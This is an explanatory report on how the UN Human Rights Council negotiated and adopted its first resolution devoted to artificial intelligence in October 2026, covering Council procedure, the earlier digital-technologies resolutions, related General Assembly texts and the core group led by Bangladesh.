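# How the UN Human Rights Council negotiated and adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence, October 2026

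## How does a resolution pass through the Human Rights Council?

On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva, adopted a resolution titled "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights". It was the Council's first resolution specifically on artificial intelligence (AI). Bangladesh led the work on it with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, and no member asked for a vote. According to a same-day summary by the Swiss news agency ATS, in La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the resolution's central demand is that AI systems comply with international law at every stage, from manufacture to use.

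### Members and observers

The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states sit, created the Council in March 2006 and elects its members. A member serves for three years and can serve two terms in a row before it has to leave for a while. Each region has a fixed number of seats. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council to Hold its Sixty-Third Regular Session* (2026) names the states that held them in October 2026; by region, they were these:

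| Region | Seats | Members in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | Angola, Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, South Africa |
| Asia and the Pacific | 13 | China, Cyprus, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Japan, Kuwait, Marshall Islands, Pakistan, Qatar, Republic of Korea, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Mexico |
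| Western Europe and others | 7 | France, Iceland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | 6 | Albania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, North Macedonia, Slovenia |

Every other UN member state can take part as an observer. Observers can write a draft resolution, run the talks on it, present it, speak in debates and add their names to other states' drafts, but they cannot vote. Only two of the eight states behind the AI resolution, Egypt and Kuwait, had seats, so Bangladesh brought the Council a text it could not have voted on. This is normal. Guatemala and El Salvador, also observers, announced drafts for the same session, and the group that Japan led on leprosy in July 2026 included Fiji, Kyrgyzstan and Morocco, none of them members at the time.

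The United States had no seat either. In February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the country to stop taking part in the Council and not to stand for election to it. Observers can't vote, but they can speak and join the talks on a draft. Under the order, the United States would no longer do either.

### From announcement to tabled draft

The first public step is an announcement at the organizational meeting the Council holds before each session. The President goes through the programme of work, and delegations say what they plan to present. Ambassador Sidharto Reza Suryodipuro of Indonesia chaired the meeting for the 63rd session on 24 August 2026, two weeks before the session opened on 7 September. The United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*, an unofficial, machine-generated transcript, shows how much the announcements varied.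 El Salvador already had two dates for talks on a youth resolution. The Marshall Islands described its draft on the legacy of nuclear testing as a "technical rollover", a renewal of existing work with few changes. Egypt and Mexico were still discussing what to do about their usual text on terrorism. Bangladesh gave the title of the AI draft and placed it under agenda item three, which covers the promotion and protection of all human rights. It said it wanted a text the Council could adopt by consensus.

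A draft's core group, or main sponsors, are the states that write it, run the talks on it and present it. Once they have a draft, they hold informal consultations, where they take other states and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) through the text and hear objections. Under resolution 5/1, the 2007 institution-building text that set out how the UN Human Rights Council would work, sponsors should hold at least one open round of consultations on a draft before the Council considers it for action. *Draft Resolutions* (2025), a note for that August's organizational meeting that the Geneva NGO GCHRAGD has put online, reminded delegations of this rule.

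A round of consultations on the AI draft was scheduled for Thursday 17 September, from 9:00 to 10:30 in Room XI of the Palais des Nations. According to the UN Human Rights Council's online schedule, *63rd regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), two other consultations, on children's access to food and on Indigenous peoples, began at the same time in other rooms. A formal panel on the 60th anniversary of the two main human rights covenants opened in the Assembly Hall at 10:00. In all, the schedule listed seven consultations on six drafts that day. A mission with only a few diplomats would have had to choose among them, and a state that missed the AI meeting had to make its points to the core group in some other way.

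Informal consultations usually leave no official record. Outsiders learn what a delegation asked for only if someone who was there publishes it, or if they can compare an earlier draft with a later one.

The deadline for submitting drafts fell a week after that meeting, at 1 p.m. on Thursday 24 September. The Council could extend it by up to 24 hours, but had to approve the extension before the deadline passed. Sponsors submit drafts through an online platform, e-deleGATE. Other states use the same platform to become co-sponsors, adding their names in support of a text they did not lead. A submitted text is known as a tabled draft and has a number. At this session, the number was A/HRC/63/L. followed by a figure, where 63 stands for the session and L for "limited distribution".

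### Revisions, amendments and the cost estimate

A tabled draft can still change before the Council decides on it. Its sponsors can submit a replacement, which carries the suffix "Rev.1", or make an oral revision by reading out changes in the meeting. They can also do both. In the order of business that the UN Human Rights Council (2026) posted for 7 July, during the previous session, a draft on child, early and forced marriage appears as L.24/Rev.1 with the words "oral revision" beside it, because its sponsors had replaced the text once and still had changes to read out.

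A state outside the core group cannot revise the draft, but it can propose a written amendment, which the Council considers before the draft itself. States proposed 20 written amendments at the session of June and July 2026, and none passed, according to the *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) by the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank. The Council voted down nine, and the states behind the other eleven withdrew them. Some of those withdrawals may have followed a compromise with the draft's sponsors, but the totals do not show how many. This record suggests that a delegation with a serious objection does better to raise it in the informal consultations, while the core group is still writing.

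Many resolutions also cost money to carry out. If a draft asks for a report, a panel discussion or an investigation, the UN secretariat estimates the cost, which diplomats call the programme budget implications, or PBI. Members learn the estimate before they decide on the draft. When the Council took up a draft on South Sudan at its 58th session, in 2025, the President announced that it would cost $5,869,800, according to a Council summary record. The UN was short of cash in 2026, so sponsors had reason to keep the estimate low. In August, Indonesia promised that its draft on children's food would ask for nothing that needed a PBI.

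### The decision

The Council reserved the end of the session for decisions, from the afternoon of Monday 5 October until the session closed on Wednesday 7 October. It adopted 37 resolutions at the session, according to *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), an assessment for the International Commission of Jurists, an NGO of judges and lawyers. The AI text came up on Tuesday 6 October, and ATS reported its adoption at 3:04 that afternoon.

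Each draft goes through the same routine. The United Nations' *33rd Meeting*, an unofficial transcript of the session on 7 July 2026, shows it for a draft on discrimination against people with leprosy. Japan introduced the draft and thanked its 51 co-sponsors, and the President said that 24 more had joined. He then called on members for general comments, and Ethiopia, Estonia (for the European Union), Indonesia, Cuba and Thailand spoke. He announced that there was a cost estimate and invited explanations of vote, but nobody asked to speak. When he asked whether anyone requested a vote, nobody did. He then asked whether the Council could adopt the draft without one, waited for objections, and declared it adopted.

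The Council adopts a draft without a vote, which diplomats also call adoption by consensus, if no member asks for one. Members do not each have to express approval, so a state can join the consensus on a text that does not fully match its wishes. Cuba, for example, backed the leprosy draft, which was to end the post of the independent expert on the subject, even though it said that it supported the expert's mandate and that much work remained.

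Any one member can break this pattern by calling a vote. The next item that day was a Cuban draft to renew the mandate of an expert on international solidarity. The United Kingdom said that the concept had no settled place in international law and was outside the Council's proper scope, so it would call a vote and vote against. Japan said it would also vote against. A recorded vote is decided by a simple majority of the members present and voting, and the result shows how each member voted.

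The Council adopts most resolutions without a vote, though. The Universal Rights Group counted 28 texts adopted at that session, 25 by consensus and three by vote. The lack of a vote on a thematic resolution is therefore only weak evidence that states were enthusiastic about it.

### Explaining a position and leaving the consensus

A member with doubts about a text has choices between silence and a vote. The milder one is an explanation of position. Here the state says how it reads the resolution, or what it objects to in it, and remains part of the consensus. It might say, for instance, that it understands a certain paragraph to create no new obligations. (If there is a vote, the same kind of speech is an explanation of vote. The President tends to use that name when he offers the floor, whether or not a vote follows.)

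Dissociation goes further. The state declares that it does not join the consensus on the whole text or on a particular paragraph, but it does not ask for a vote. According to Morocco World News, China and India did this in 2023, when the Council adopted a resolution on new digital technologies that dealt in part with AI. China referred to "controversial" elements without saying which ones.

Neither dissociating from a paragraph nor explaining a position changes the formal outcome. The resolution stands unchanged, and the UN still lists it as adopted without a vote. But these statements affect what a state can argue later. Drafters like to copy wording from earlier UN texts, which they call agreed language, on the ground that states have already accepted it. A state that dissociated itself from a paragraph can reply that it never accepted the wording. A state that only explained its position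 has a weaker argument because it joined the consensus, but it can still cite the interpretation it gave at the time. A state that stayed silent has no statement to cite. The list of resolutions adopted by consensus is therefore a poor guide to what governments think of them unless it is read alongside these statements.

### Legal force

UN Geneva describes the Council as a body that makes recommendations. The Council's resolutions are not treaties and do not legally bind states, so a government does not break international law by ignoring one. A resolution adopted by consensus has no more legal force than one adopted by a narrow majority.

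Much of the text in Council resolutions repeats duties that states already have under treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state that has ratified the covenant must respect privacy and freedom of expression whether or not a resolution mentions them, and whether or not AI is involved. The treaty makes these duties binding, and the resolution adds at most an agreed view of how they apply to a new technology. Courts and legislatures can use that view as guidance, but they do not have to follow it.

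The other qualification is that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) treats a Council request for a report as an instruction. Awa Dabo, the Deputy High Commissioner, told the organizational meeting on 24 August that her office makes every effort to fulfil the mandates the Council gives it, then listed those it had delayed or cut back for lack of money. The Council can also use this power to set up investigations that the country concerned does not want. Velez reports that at the 63rd session it renewed its monitoring and investigative mandates on Russia, Sudan and Venezuela, each by a vote. On AI, the Council used this power only to request a report from OHCHR and a discussion at a later session.

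## Had the Council not already dealt with artificial intelligence?

The Council had asked for work on AI and human rights several times before October 2026, so the request for a report was not new. In 2023 it had also adopted about a page of text on how AI systems should respect those rights. But it had never adopted a resolution specifically on AI. Some states doubted that new initiatives of any kind were a good use of the UN's shrinking budget.

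### The claim to be first

Bangladesh's mission in Geneva announced the adoption in a press release. *UN adopts Bangladesh-led resolution on AI* (bdnews24.com, 2026, title translated from Bangla), a report on the announcement, opens by stating that the Council had for the first time adopted by consensus a Bangladesh-led resolution on AI and human rights. This could mean that the Council had never adopted a resolution on AI, or only that it had never adopted one led by Bangladesh. The site quotes the mission's own phrase, "an important milestone".

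Similar claims had already been made about other texts. Press reports in July 2023 described resolution 53/29, on digital technologies, as the Council's first look at AI. In *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the series that includes 53/29 the Council's first to address the overall human rights implications of new technologies, including AI and big data.

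The Korean claim needs a qualification, because the first two resolutions in the series, from 2019 and 2021, never mention AI. They deal with "new and emerging digital technologies", a phrase broad enough to include it. The 2023 resolution has a paragraph on AI, but it is one of nine numbered paragraphs in a text about digital technologies in general. The 2026 resolution is the first with AI in its title and as its whole subject, though calling it "the Council's first resolution on AI" may suggest a bigger change than it was to someone who has not seen the earlier texts.

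### The digital technologies resolutions

South Korea started the series in 2019 and has introduced a new version every two years, always under the same title. In 2023 and 2025 the other main sponsors were Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore.

| Resolution | Decision | Content on AI | Main work requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41/11 (July 2019) | No vote | None by name | A report by the Council's Advisory Committee and a panel discussion |
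| 47/23 (July 2021) | 44 to 0, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining | None by name | Two expert consultations, on technical standards and on technology companies, with OHCHR reports |
| 53/29 (July 2023) | No vote; China and India dissociated themselves | Two introductory paragraphs on benefits and risks, and a six-point paragraph on the AI life cycle | A map of the UN's human rights work on digital technologies, and more work on technology companies |
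| 59/11 (July 2025) | No vote | AI among the technologies covered, by South Korea's account | A study of the duties of states and companies, and a meeting open to companies and NGOs |

In the first of them, the two-page *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019), the UN Human Rights Council observed that the effects of rapid technological change "are not fully understood". It asked its Advisory Committee, a body of independent experts, to study these effects and recommend how the Council could respond.

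The next version, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), was longer and more specific. It named rights that digital technologies could put at risk, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the right to a remedy. It also stressed safeguards, human oversight, and respect for human rights in rules on the "conception, design, use, development, further deployment" of these technologies. ATS summarised the 2026 text as saying that AI must comply with international law from manufacture to use, an idea the Council had already set out in 2021 for digital technologies as a group. Bangladesh and Nepal, both members at the time, voted for the 2021 text.

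### What resolution 53/29 added

The third version, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), was the first to mention AI by name. The London NGO Global Partners Digital followed the negotiations closely and submitted written comments. Its analysis, *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), reports that the core group chose to focus that year's renewal on AI.

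A UN resolution has a preamble, which sets out background and principles, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain what the body calls for or decides. In separate paragraphs of the preamble to 53/29, the Council said that AI systems could improve health care, education and access to information, among other things, if they had adequate safeguards, and could seriously endanger privacy, free expression, equal treatment and fair trials if they did not. It listed facial recognition, tracking, profiling, predicting behaviour, scoring individuals and generating realistic images as uses that could carry such risks.

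The paragraph on dangers ends with the resolution's strongest words on AI: "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". Global Partners Digital, Article 19 and other NGOs had asked for the text to go further and recommend halting or banning AI systems whose uses are incompatible with human rights law, as OHCHR had done in a 2021 report on privacy. Global Partners Digital called the final sentence a weakened compromise.

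The sentence may be even weaker than the NGO thought. The resolution lists behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals among uses that can bring serious risks *without appropriate safeguards*, but the NGO's analysis treats them as the resolution's examples of unacceptable uses. The Council did not identify any application as unacceptable in itself, so a government that scores its citizens could accept the whole paragraph and say that it has safeguards.

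Paragraph 3 is the part that deals only with AI. In it the Council highlighted the need to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems and, to that end, to pay particular attention to six things:

- protecting people from harm, including through safety measures, human rights impact assessments, human oversight, legal responsibility and remedies
- protecting people from discrimination, in part by making sure that training data are accurate and representative and by auditing them for bias
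- promoting transparency, and adequate explanations of decisions that AI supports
- handling data in line with human rights law, from collection to deletion
- strengthening, where necessary, states' capacity to oversee AI and enforce rules on it
- promoting research and good practice to prevent AI from spreading disinformation and hate speech, while protecting free expression

The resolution covers a lot of ground, and drafters of later texts could copy from it. But its verbs are weak, and phrases like "highlights the importance of the need to" and "pay particular attention to" leave governments a lot of discretion. Global Partners Digital regretted that the resolution was not more explicit about putting safeguards in place *before* AI systems are released or used. It also noted that the resolution did not mention migrants and refugees, whom AI systems in border control can harm. The resolution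 does not mention military AI, even to exclude it.

Alongside these paragraphs, the Council asked OHCHR to advise states that request help on digital technologies and AI, and to continue applying the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies. Under this 2011 UN standard, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. The Council also asked for a report mapping what the UN human rights system had already done on digital technologies, "including artificial intelligence", and identifying the gaps.

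OHCHR delivered its mapping report by the middle of 2024. The report covered work in this field by the Council, OHCHR itself, the committees that monitor human rights treaties and the Council's independent experts, and it recommended ways to fill the gaps. Its summary appears in the *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) produced for a student simulation of the Council.

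### From a map to a study of duties

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the fourth resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), on 7 July 2025, building on that inventory. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions* (2025), the Council asked OHCHR for a study clarifying the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies "across the life cycle of new and emerging digital technologies". The study was due at the 62nd session, in June and July 2026. The Council also asked OHCHR to hold a meeting with governments, companies, NGOs and others before the 64th session, and to report on it at that session.

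South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the resolution was meant to make norms more consistent by coordinating the discussions already under way in different places. It reported that the resolution provided for regular meetings of the relevant UN human rights bodies to this end. The sponsors of the older series had thus made coordination a main theme a year before Bangladesh announced its draft.

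An OHCHR report on AI did reach the 62nd session. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, describes how the report examines the application of human rights law when states design, buy, sell or operate AI systems. The report recommends that states check systematically for human rights risks, especially in high-risk public and military uses. It may be the study that 59/11 called for, since the session and the life-cycle approach match. But the Council had asked about digital technologies in general, not just AI, so the report could be a separate piece of work.

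### AI in the Council's other texts

The Council also addressed AI outside the digital technologies series, in its resolutions on privacy. In September 2019, two months after the first Korean-led resolution, it adopted resolution 42/15 on the right to privacy in the digital age. In it, the Council asked OHCHR to hold an expert seminar and write a report on how AI, including profiling, automated decisions and machine learning, could affect privacy. That request led to the 2021 report that the NGOs used in their campaign for a ban. The Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed information service on digital policy, lists AI among the regular subjects of the privacy resolutions, along with mass surveillance and the responsibilities of companies.

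Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution Urges Governments to End Use of Imprisonment for Media Offences* reports that the Council also asked OHCHR to study new threats to freedom of expression, including those from the misuse of AI. The study is due at the 67th session, which should fall in early 2028.

Other initiatives at the 63rd session also concerned AI or digital technologies, according to the transcript of the United Nations organizational meeting. Poland planned an event on 23 September about an Advisory Committee study titled "Impact of AI Systems on Good Governance". Australia and Timor-Leste were preparing a resolution on the work of national human rights institutions in the digital space, and Australia mentioned AI as one of the technologies these institutions should monitor. Armenia had a draft on women and girls and digital technologies.

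### What the General Assembly had already agreed

Negotiators could also draw on the General Assembly's work, most usefully resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The United States led it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. In the resolution, the Assembly stated that human rights apply throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It also called on states to refrain from or stop using systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights.

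On this point the Assembly went further than the Council had eight months earlier. The Council had observed that some applications present an unacceptable risk, while the Assembly told governments what to do about systems that cannot comply. Neither body specified which systems it meant. Resolution 78/265 was very useful to the drafters of the 2026 text because it was agreed language on AI specifically. Its main limitation is that it applies only to non-military AI, so states could cite it as a precedent for excluding military systems but not for asking the Council to address them.

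The Assembly also had a broader human rights text, Resolution 78/213 of December 2023, on promoting and protecting human rights in the context of digital technologies, including AI. NGOs saw early on that this resolution and the American-led text needed to fit together. In a joint statement on the American-led text, Article 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a group of them pointed to 78/213, the privacy resolutions and the High Commissioner's work on generative AI.

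In October 2025 states were updating resolution 78/213. The diplomats in charge told NGOs on a call that they planned to add eight elements, including a reaffirmation of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, asked them to bring in other international processes too, "to avoid fragmentation or overlaps". Resolution 80/215 appears to be the outcome. The Assembly adopted it by a vote, so its wording is less valuable as agreed language than that of a text adopted by consensus.

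Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted in August 2025, set the terms for two new processes: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on the opportunities and risks of AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Human rights negotiators could reuse less of this resolution's text than they could of 78/265. But by the time Bangladesh announced its draft, the resolution had given the UN a new expert body and a new forum for AI, in addition to the Council's own work.

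### The case against another resolution

Concern about overlap predated the Bangladeshi initiative. In 2023 Global Partners Digital warned that OHCHR's growing role could duplicate other UN efforts "in an already overcrowded field". The Council added to these efforts in February 2024, when its President appointed co-facilitators to lead discussions on new technologies, AI and the digital divide. The co-facilitators held a meeting that July. Its outline, the UN Human Rights Council's *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024), lists states, other international organisations in Geneva, NGOs, academics and companies as participants.

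By August 2026 the UN's cash shortage had made the concern more pressing. At the United Nations organizational meeting on 24 August, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo reminded delegations of OHCHR's online tool for finding overlaps between resolutions. She also cited a new report by the Secretary-General on UN mandates, which lists duplication and weak coordination among the main problems. The European Union asked every delegation to help make the best use of OHCHR's resources.

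The objection to the AI draft is mainly about timing. OHCHR had finished its map in 2024. The study of legal duties was due in mid-2026, and the meeting that resolution 59/11 required was still to come, probably between the 63rd and 64th sessions. If the series stayed on its two-year cycle, South Korea and its partners would bring a new text in mid-2027, when they could take account of all three. A separate AI resolution in October 2026 would order more work before the Council had seen the results of what it had already ordered. It would also make states negotiate some of the same questions twice within a year, and if the two texts differed, a government could cite whichever suited it.

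South Korea came near to making this argument on 24 August, but no delegation made it openly. Speaking for the core group of the older series, South Korea announced a joint statement, for the coming session, on the human rights implications of new technologies, including AI. The statement would also address "coherence across the Council's work, and the effective use of existing processes and resources". South Korea encouraged states to take part in the meeting required by 59/11. It added that it and its partners would not bring back their resolution on local government until September 2027, and that it hoped others would make similar efforts.

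South Korea did not mention the AI draft in its remarks, which could equally reflect a general campaign to save money or an objection to Bangladesh's plan. The joint statement might settle the question, but no published text or list of signatories has been found.

It would be particularly useful to know whether Austria signed, because it was a main sponsor of 59/11 and then joined Bangladesh's core group. The UN's catalogue entry for the draft of 59/11 lists 40 states that sponsored it before it was adopted without a vote. Greece is on that list, but the other six states in Bangladesh's group are not. They may have joined later, since South Korea eventually counted more than 60 co-sponsors. Austria's presence in both groups is some evidence that the new text was not simply a rival to the old series, though the other five main sponsors of 59/11 may not have been happy with it.

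### Bangladesh's answer

Before South Korea spoke, Bangladesh's representative had told the meeting that the group was "fully mindful" of the UN's existing work on technology and human rights. The representative said the initiative was "not intended to duplicate existing processes or to create parallel mechanisms". It would build on existing work and provide "a focused opportunity" to consider how human rights principles apply as AI systems come to influence more of people's lives. Egypt also said the draft would build on the Council's thematic work and on the wider UN discussions of AI governance.

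The promise about parallel mechanisms was kept. The Council did not appoint a new expert on AI or create a working group or a permanent forum.

The promise to avoid duplication is harder to defend. Both 59/11 and the new resolution cover the whole life of a technology and start from existing human rights law. In each, the Council requested an OHCHR report and a discussion. The clearest difference in subject is that 59/11 covers all new digital technologies, while the new text covers only AI. That difference is smaller if the 2026 OHCHR report was the study requested under 59/11, because OHCHR would then have already used the older mandate to write specifically about AI.

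The themes that Bangladesh stressed in August were also not new to the Council. Bangladesh spoke of AI that influences or supports decisions about individuals, and paragraph 3 of resolution 53/29 deals with explaining such decisions. Bangladesh also wanted the discussion to include international cooperation, capacity-building and meaningful participation. Resolution 53/29 includes all three, and in it the Council recognised that developing countries in particular need cooperation to benefit from new technologies.

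A separate resolution could still be useful. In a text about every digital technology, AI shares limited space with technical standards, digital divides and the conduct of technology companies, and the Council had never turned its 2023 list of concerns into direct calls on governments. A resolution on AI alone gave it room to do so. But the list of topics does little to justify a second text. The justification depends on whether the sponsors could get firmer wording than "pay particular attention to", and on whether OHCHR's next report goes beyond its earlier ones. If South Korea and its partners renew their own series in 2027, they will have to decide how much of AI to leave to the newer resolution.

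## Who proposed the resolution, and how was it negotiated?

Bangladesh announced the draft on 24 August 2026, six weeks before the Council adopted it, and named only Egypt and Nepal as partners that day. The consultations with known dates all took place within three days in mid-September. By October, the core group had eight members.

### The announcement

Bangladesh's representative, speaking for "Bangladesh, Egypt, Nepal, and other members of our core group," began with the benefits of AI. According to the UN transcript, the representative said AI was already changing access to information, education and health care, as well as scientific research, public services and economic opportunities. The group therefore approached AI "first and foremost" as something that could advance human rights, sustainable development and innovation.

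Bangladesh's representative spent one sentence on the dangers, saying that AI "also raises important human rights considerations", particularly where it influences or supports decisions about individuals. Bangladesh gave no example of harm and didn't mention surveillance, discrimination or technology companies, all of which the Council had covered in earlier texts. Egypt spoke a few speakers later and presented the initiative in much the same order, though it used the word "risks".

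Both states wanted to apply existing international human rights law to AI. This was a cautious choice, because a sponsor that applies existing treaties to a new technology can say it is asking governments only for what they have already promised. It does not have to persuade them to accept a new obligation, as it would if it proposed a new right. But the old rules may be a poor fit for some of the problems AI creates. Bangladesh left some room for this in its wording, since it wanted the Council to consider how established principles "can remain meaningful and effective" as AI spreads.

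Bangladesh wanted the discussion to include international cooperation and participation, as well as capacity-building (helping states acquire the skills, institutions and equipment they lack). It promised open and transparent talks with all member states and "relevant stakeholders", a term that normally includes NGOs and companies.

Neither speaker gave a date for consultations, said what the draft would ask OHCHR to do, or mentioned its cost. Several other delegations had promised to save money. Egypt said that its youth resolution would be concise and make efficient use of the Council's resources, and that its talks with Mexico on the terrorism text were taking the efficiency drive into account, but it gave no such assurance about the AI draft. South Korea's call for coherence in the Council's work came later in the same meeting.

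The group's most specific goal was a text the Council could adopt by consensus. China and India, which had dissociated themselves from the 2023 resolution on digital technologies, both had seats in 2026. eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, a news report on the 2023 adoption, explains that countries sometimes dissociate themselves when they have reservations but "do not want to rock the boat". Bangladesh could therefore still get consensus even if both countries kept their reservations.

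### Türk's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a more ambitious proposal from outside the core group when the session opened on 7 September. He called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also planned to write to AI companies within days, urging them to take the steps already within their control to reduce the risks from increasingly powerful systems.

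Türk addressed his call for common limits to the governments that host AI companies and to those involved in the companies' supply chains. Bangladesh and the other states that eventually led the resolution, eight in all, were not the obvious audience, since none is home to a leading developer of AI models. China is home to such a developer and had a seat on the Council, as did Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. The United States, home to several of the largest developers, was staying away from the Council.

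The High Commissioner's proposals also differed from the aims Bangladesh and Egypt had set out in August. A red line rules out a use or capability regardless of its benefits, while the two states had spoken of balancing benefits against risks. Verification would require someone to inspect AI systems, but Bangladesh had said the group did not intend to create parallel mechanisms. The High Commissioner can urge states to adopt such ideas, but he does not negotiate resolutions, so a delegation would have had to take them up in the consultations.

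Of the initiatives announced in August, Bangladesh's was the only draft resolution with AI as its whole subject. Armenia's resolution dealt with women and girls and digital technologies in general. South Korea and its partners had announced a joint statement, which the Council does not negotiate or adopt. Arete News described countries as bringing "competing proposals" for governing AI to the Council, which makes the initiatives sound more alike than they were.

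Delegations were also discussing wording on digital technology for several other texts. Mexico planned to include some in its draft on migrants, Argentina was updating a resolution on cyber harassment, and Switzerland said its draft with Morocco on transitional justice might refer to new technologies. A delegation that accepted a phrase in one of these negotiations would have found it harder to refuse the same phrase in another.

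### Three days of consultations

The core group scheduled four rounds of informal consultations:

- Wednesday 16 September, 15:00 to 18:00, Room XI
- Thursday 17 September, 9:00 to 10:30, Room XI
- Friday 18 September, 9:00 to 10:30, Room V
- Friday 18 September, 16:30 to 18:00, Room III

This was more than the single open round that the Council expects of sponsors, but several other drafts had more time or had it spread over a longer period. The table compares the meetings scheduled up to 22 September; sponsors may have added others later.

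| Draft resolution | Rounds | Total hours | Period in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4 | 7.5 | 16–18 |
| Children's access to nutritious food | 6 | 9 | 14–21 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 6 | 9 | 11–21 |
| Youth | 4 | 6 | 9–15 |
| Women and girls and digital technologies | 3 | 4.5 | 11–18 |
| National human rights institutions | 3 | 4.5 | 9–17 |

The food draft is probably the best comparison, because Indonesia had also announced it as a new text. Its rounds took place on three days over an eight-day period, with a weekend before the last two. Delegations could send a revised paragraph to their capitals and have an answer before the next meeting. The AI rounds left only two nights between the start of the first and the end of the last. A diplomat without instructions on a new phrase can do little except reserve the government's position, so such a tight timetable tends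 to favour agreed language. The core group then had six days until the deadline to finish the draft and could talk to individual delegations in that time.

Every round of consultations on the AI resolution overlapped with talks on at least one other draft. Wednesday's round coincided with consultations on water and sanitation, and then on the nuclear legacy in the Marshall Islands. Algeria, which co-organised the AI consultations, also led the resolution on anti-personnel mines, and both of Friday's AI rounds coincided with rounds on mines. China co-hosted a three-hour session on accessibility on Friday afternoon, which overlapped with the whole of the last AI round. Such clashes are hardest on small missions, and some of the states that Bangladesh wanted to help through capacity-building have very small missions in Geneva.

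The notices for the AI rounds listed only a room, so taking part remotely may not have been possible. The European Union, by contrast, offered a hybrid format for its talks on Russia. An NGO without staff in Geneva probably had to send written comments on the AI text or work through an organisation that was there.

No first draft, list of speakers or written comments from these talks have come to light. The tabled draft's number and date, any Rev.1, amendment or oral revision, and the final count of co-sponsors have not come to light either.

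Under the Council's timetable, even the longest extension of the deadline for submitting drafts would have left at least eleven days before the adoption for co-sponsorship, amendments and revisions.

### From three named states to eight

Bangladesh's mission named all eight members of the core group when it announced the adoption on 6 October. They had become public in stages:

| State | UN regional group | Council seat in 2026 | First named publicly |
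|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Asia and the Pacific | No | 24 August |
| Egypt | Africa | Yes | 24 August |
| Nepal | Asia and the Pacific | No | 24 August |
| Algeria | Africa | No | Notices for the September talks |
| Austria | Western Europe and others | No | Notices for the September talks |
| Kuwait | Asia and the Pacific | Yes | Notices for the September talks |
| Greece | Western Europe and others | No | Announcement of the adoption |
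| Guyana | Latin America and the Caribbean | No | Announcement of the adoption |

These dates do not show exactly when each state joined. Bangladesh had already mentioned "other members" in August, so Algeria, Austria and Kuwait may have been in the group from the start. Greece and Guyana probably joined after the notices for the AI talks went up, perhaps once they had seen a draft. Those notices listed six missions as organisers and did not add "and other States", a phrase that the notices for the mines resolution included.

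By then the group included states from all of the UN's five regional groups except Eastern Europe. A wide spread of sponsors helps with consensus because governments in the Council often coordinate within blocs. A sponsor inside a bloc can explain a draft to its other members and bring back their objections.

Austria and Greece could do this in the European Union, which had nine members on the Council. Austria was also the only state in both core groups, so it knew the older series on digital technologies. Algeria, Egypt and Kuwait belong to the Arab Group, and Algeria and Egypt also belong to the African Group. Guyana was the only sponsor from Latin America and the Caribbean, where Brazil had been the link for the older series.

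Egypt was probably the most useful partner for a country without a seat on the Council. It was a member, and its other work there connected it to states with very different views. It belonged to the core group on local government with South Korea, and to one on economic and social rights with China. There is no public account of Egypt using either connection in the AI talks.

### An initiative of the Global South?

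After the session, Velez wrote for the International Commission of Jurists that the resolution was "led by Bangladesh and other Member States from the Global South". This description fits six of the eight sponsors, all members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The term "Global South" covers economies as different as Kuwait, a rich oil exporter, and Bangladesh and Nepal, which were on the UN's list of least developed countries.

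The description leaves out Austria and Greece. It could also suggest a sharper break with the older series than the membership shows, since the older core group also had two EU members, Austria and Denmark. The larger change was from South Korean to Bangladeshi leadership. South Korea is a wealthy electronics exporter with its own AI companies, while Bangladesh mostly uses AI built by others and so has more reason to worry about lacking access to the technology or a say in its rules.

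Velez reports that the resolution calls for technical capacity not to be concentrated in the hands of a few actors, and connects this to the resolution's origins. This is consistent with what Bangladesh said in August about cooperation and participation. But the 2023 resolution, led by South Korea, already included capacity-building, so its presence in the new text does not by itself show what the change of leadership achieved.

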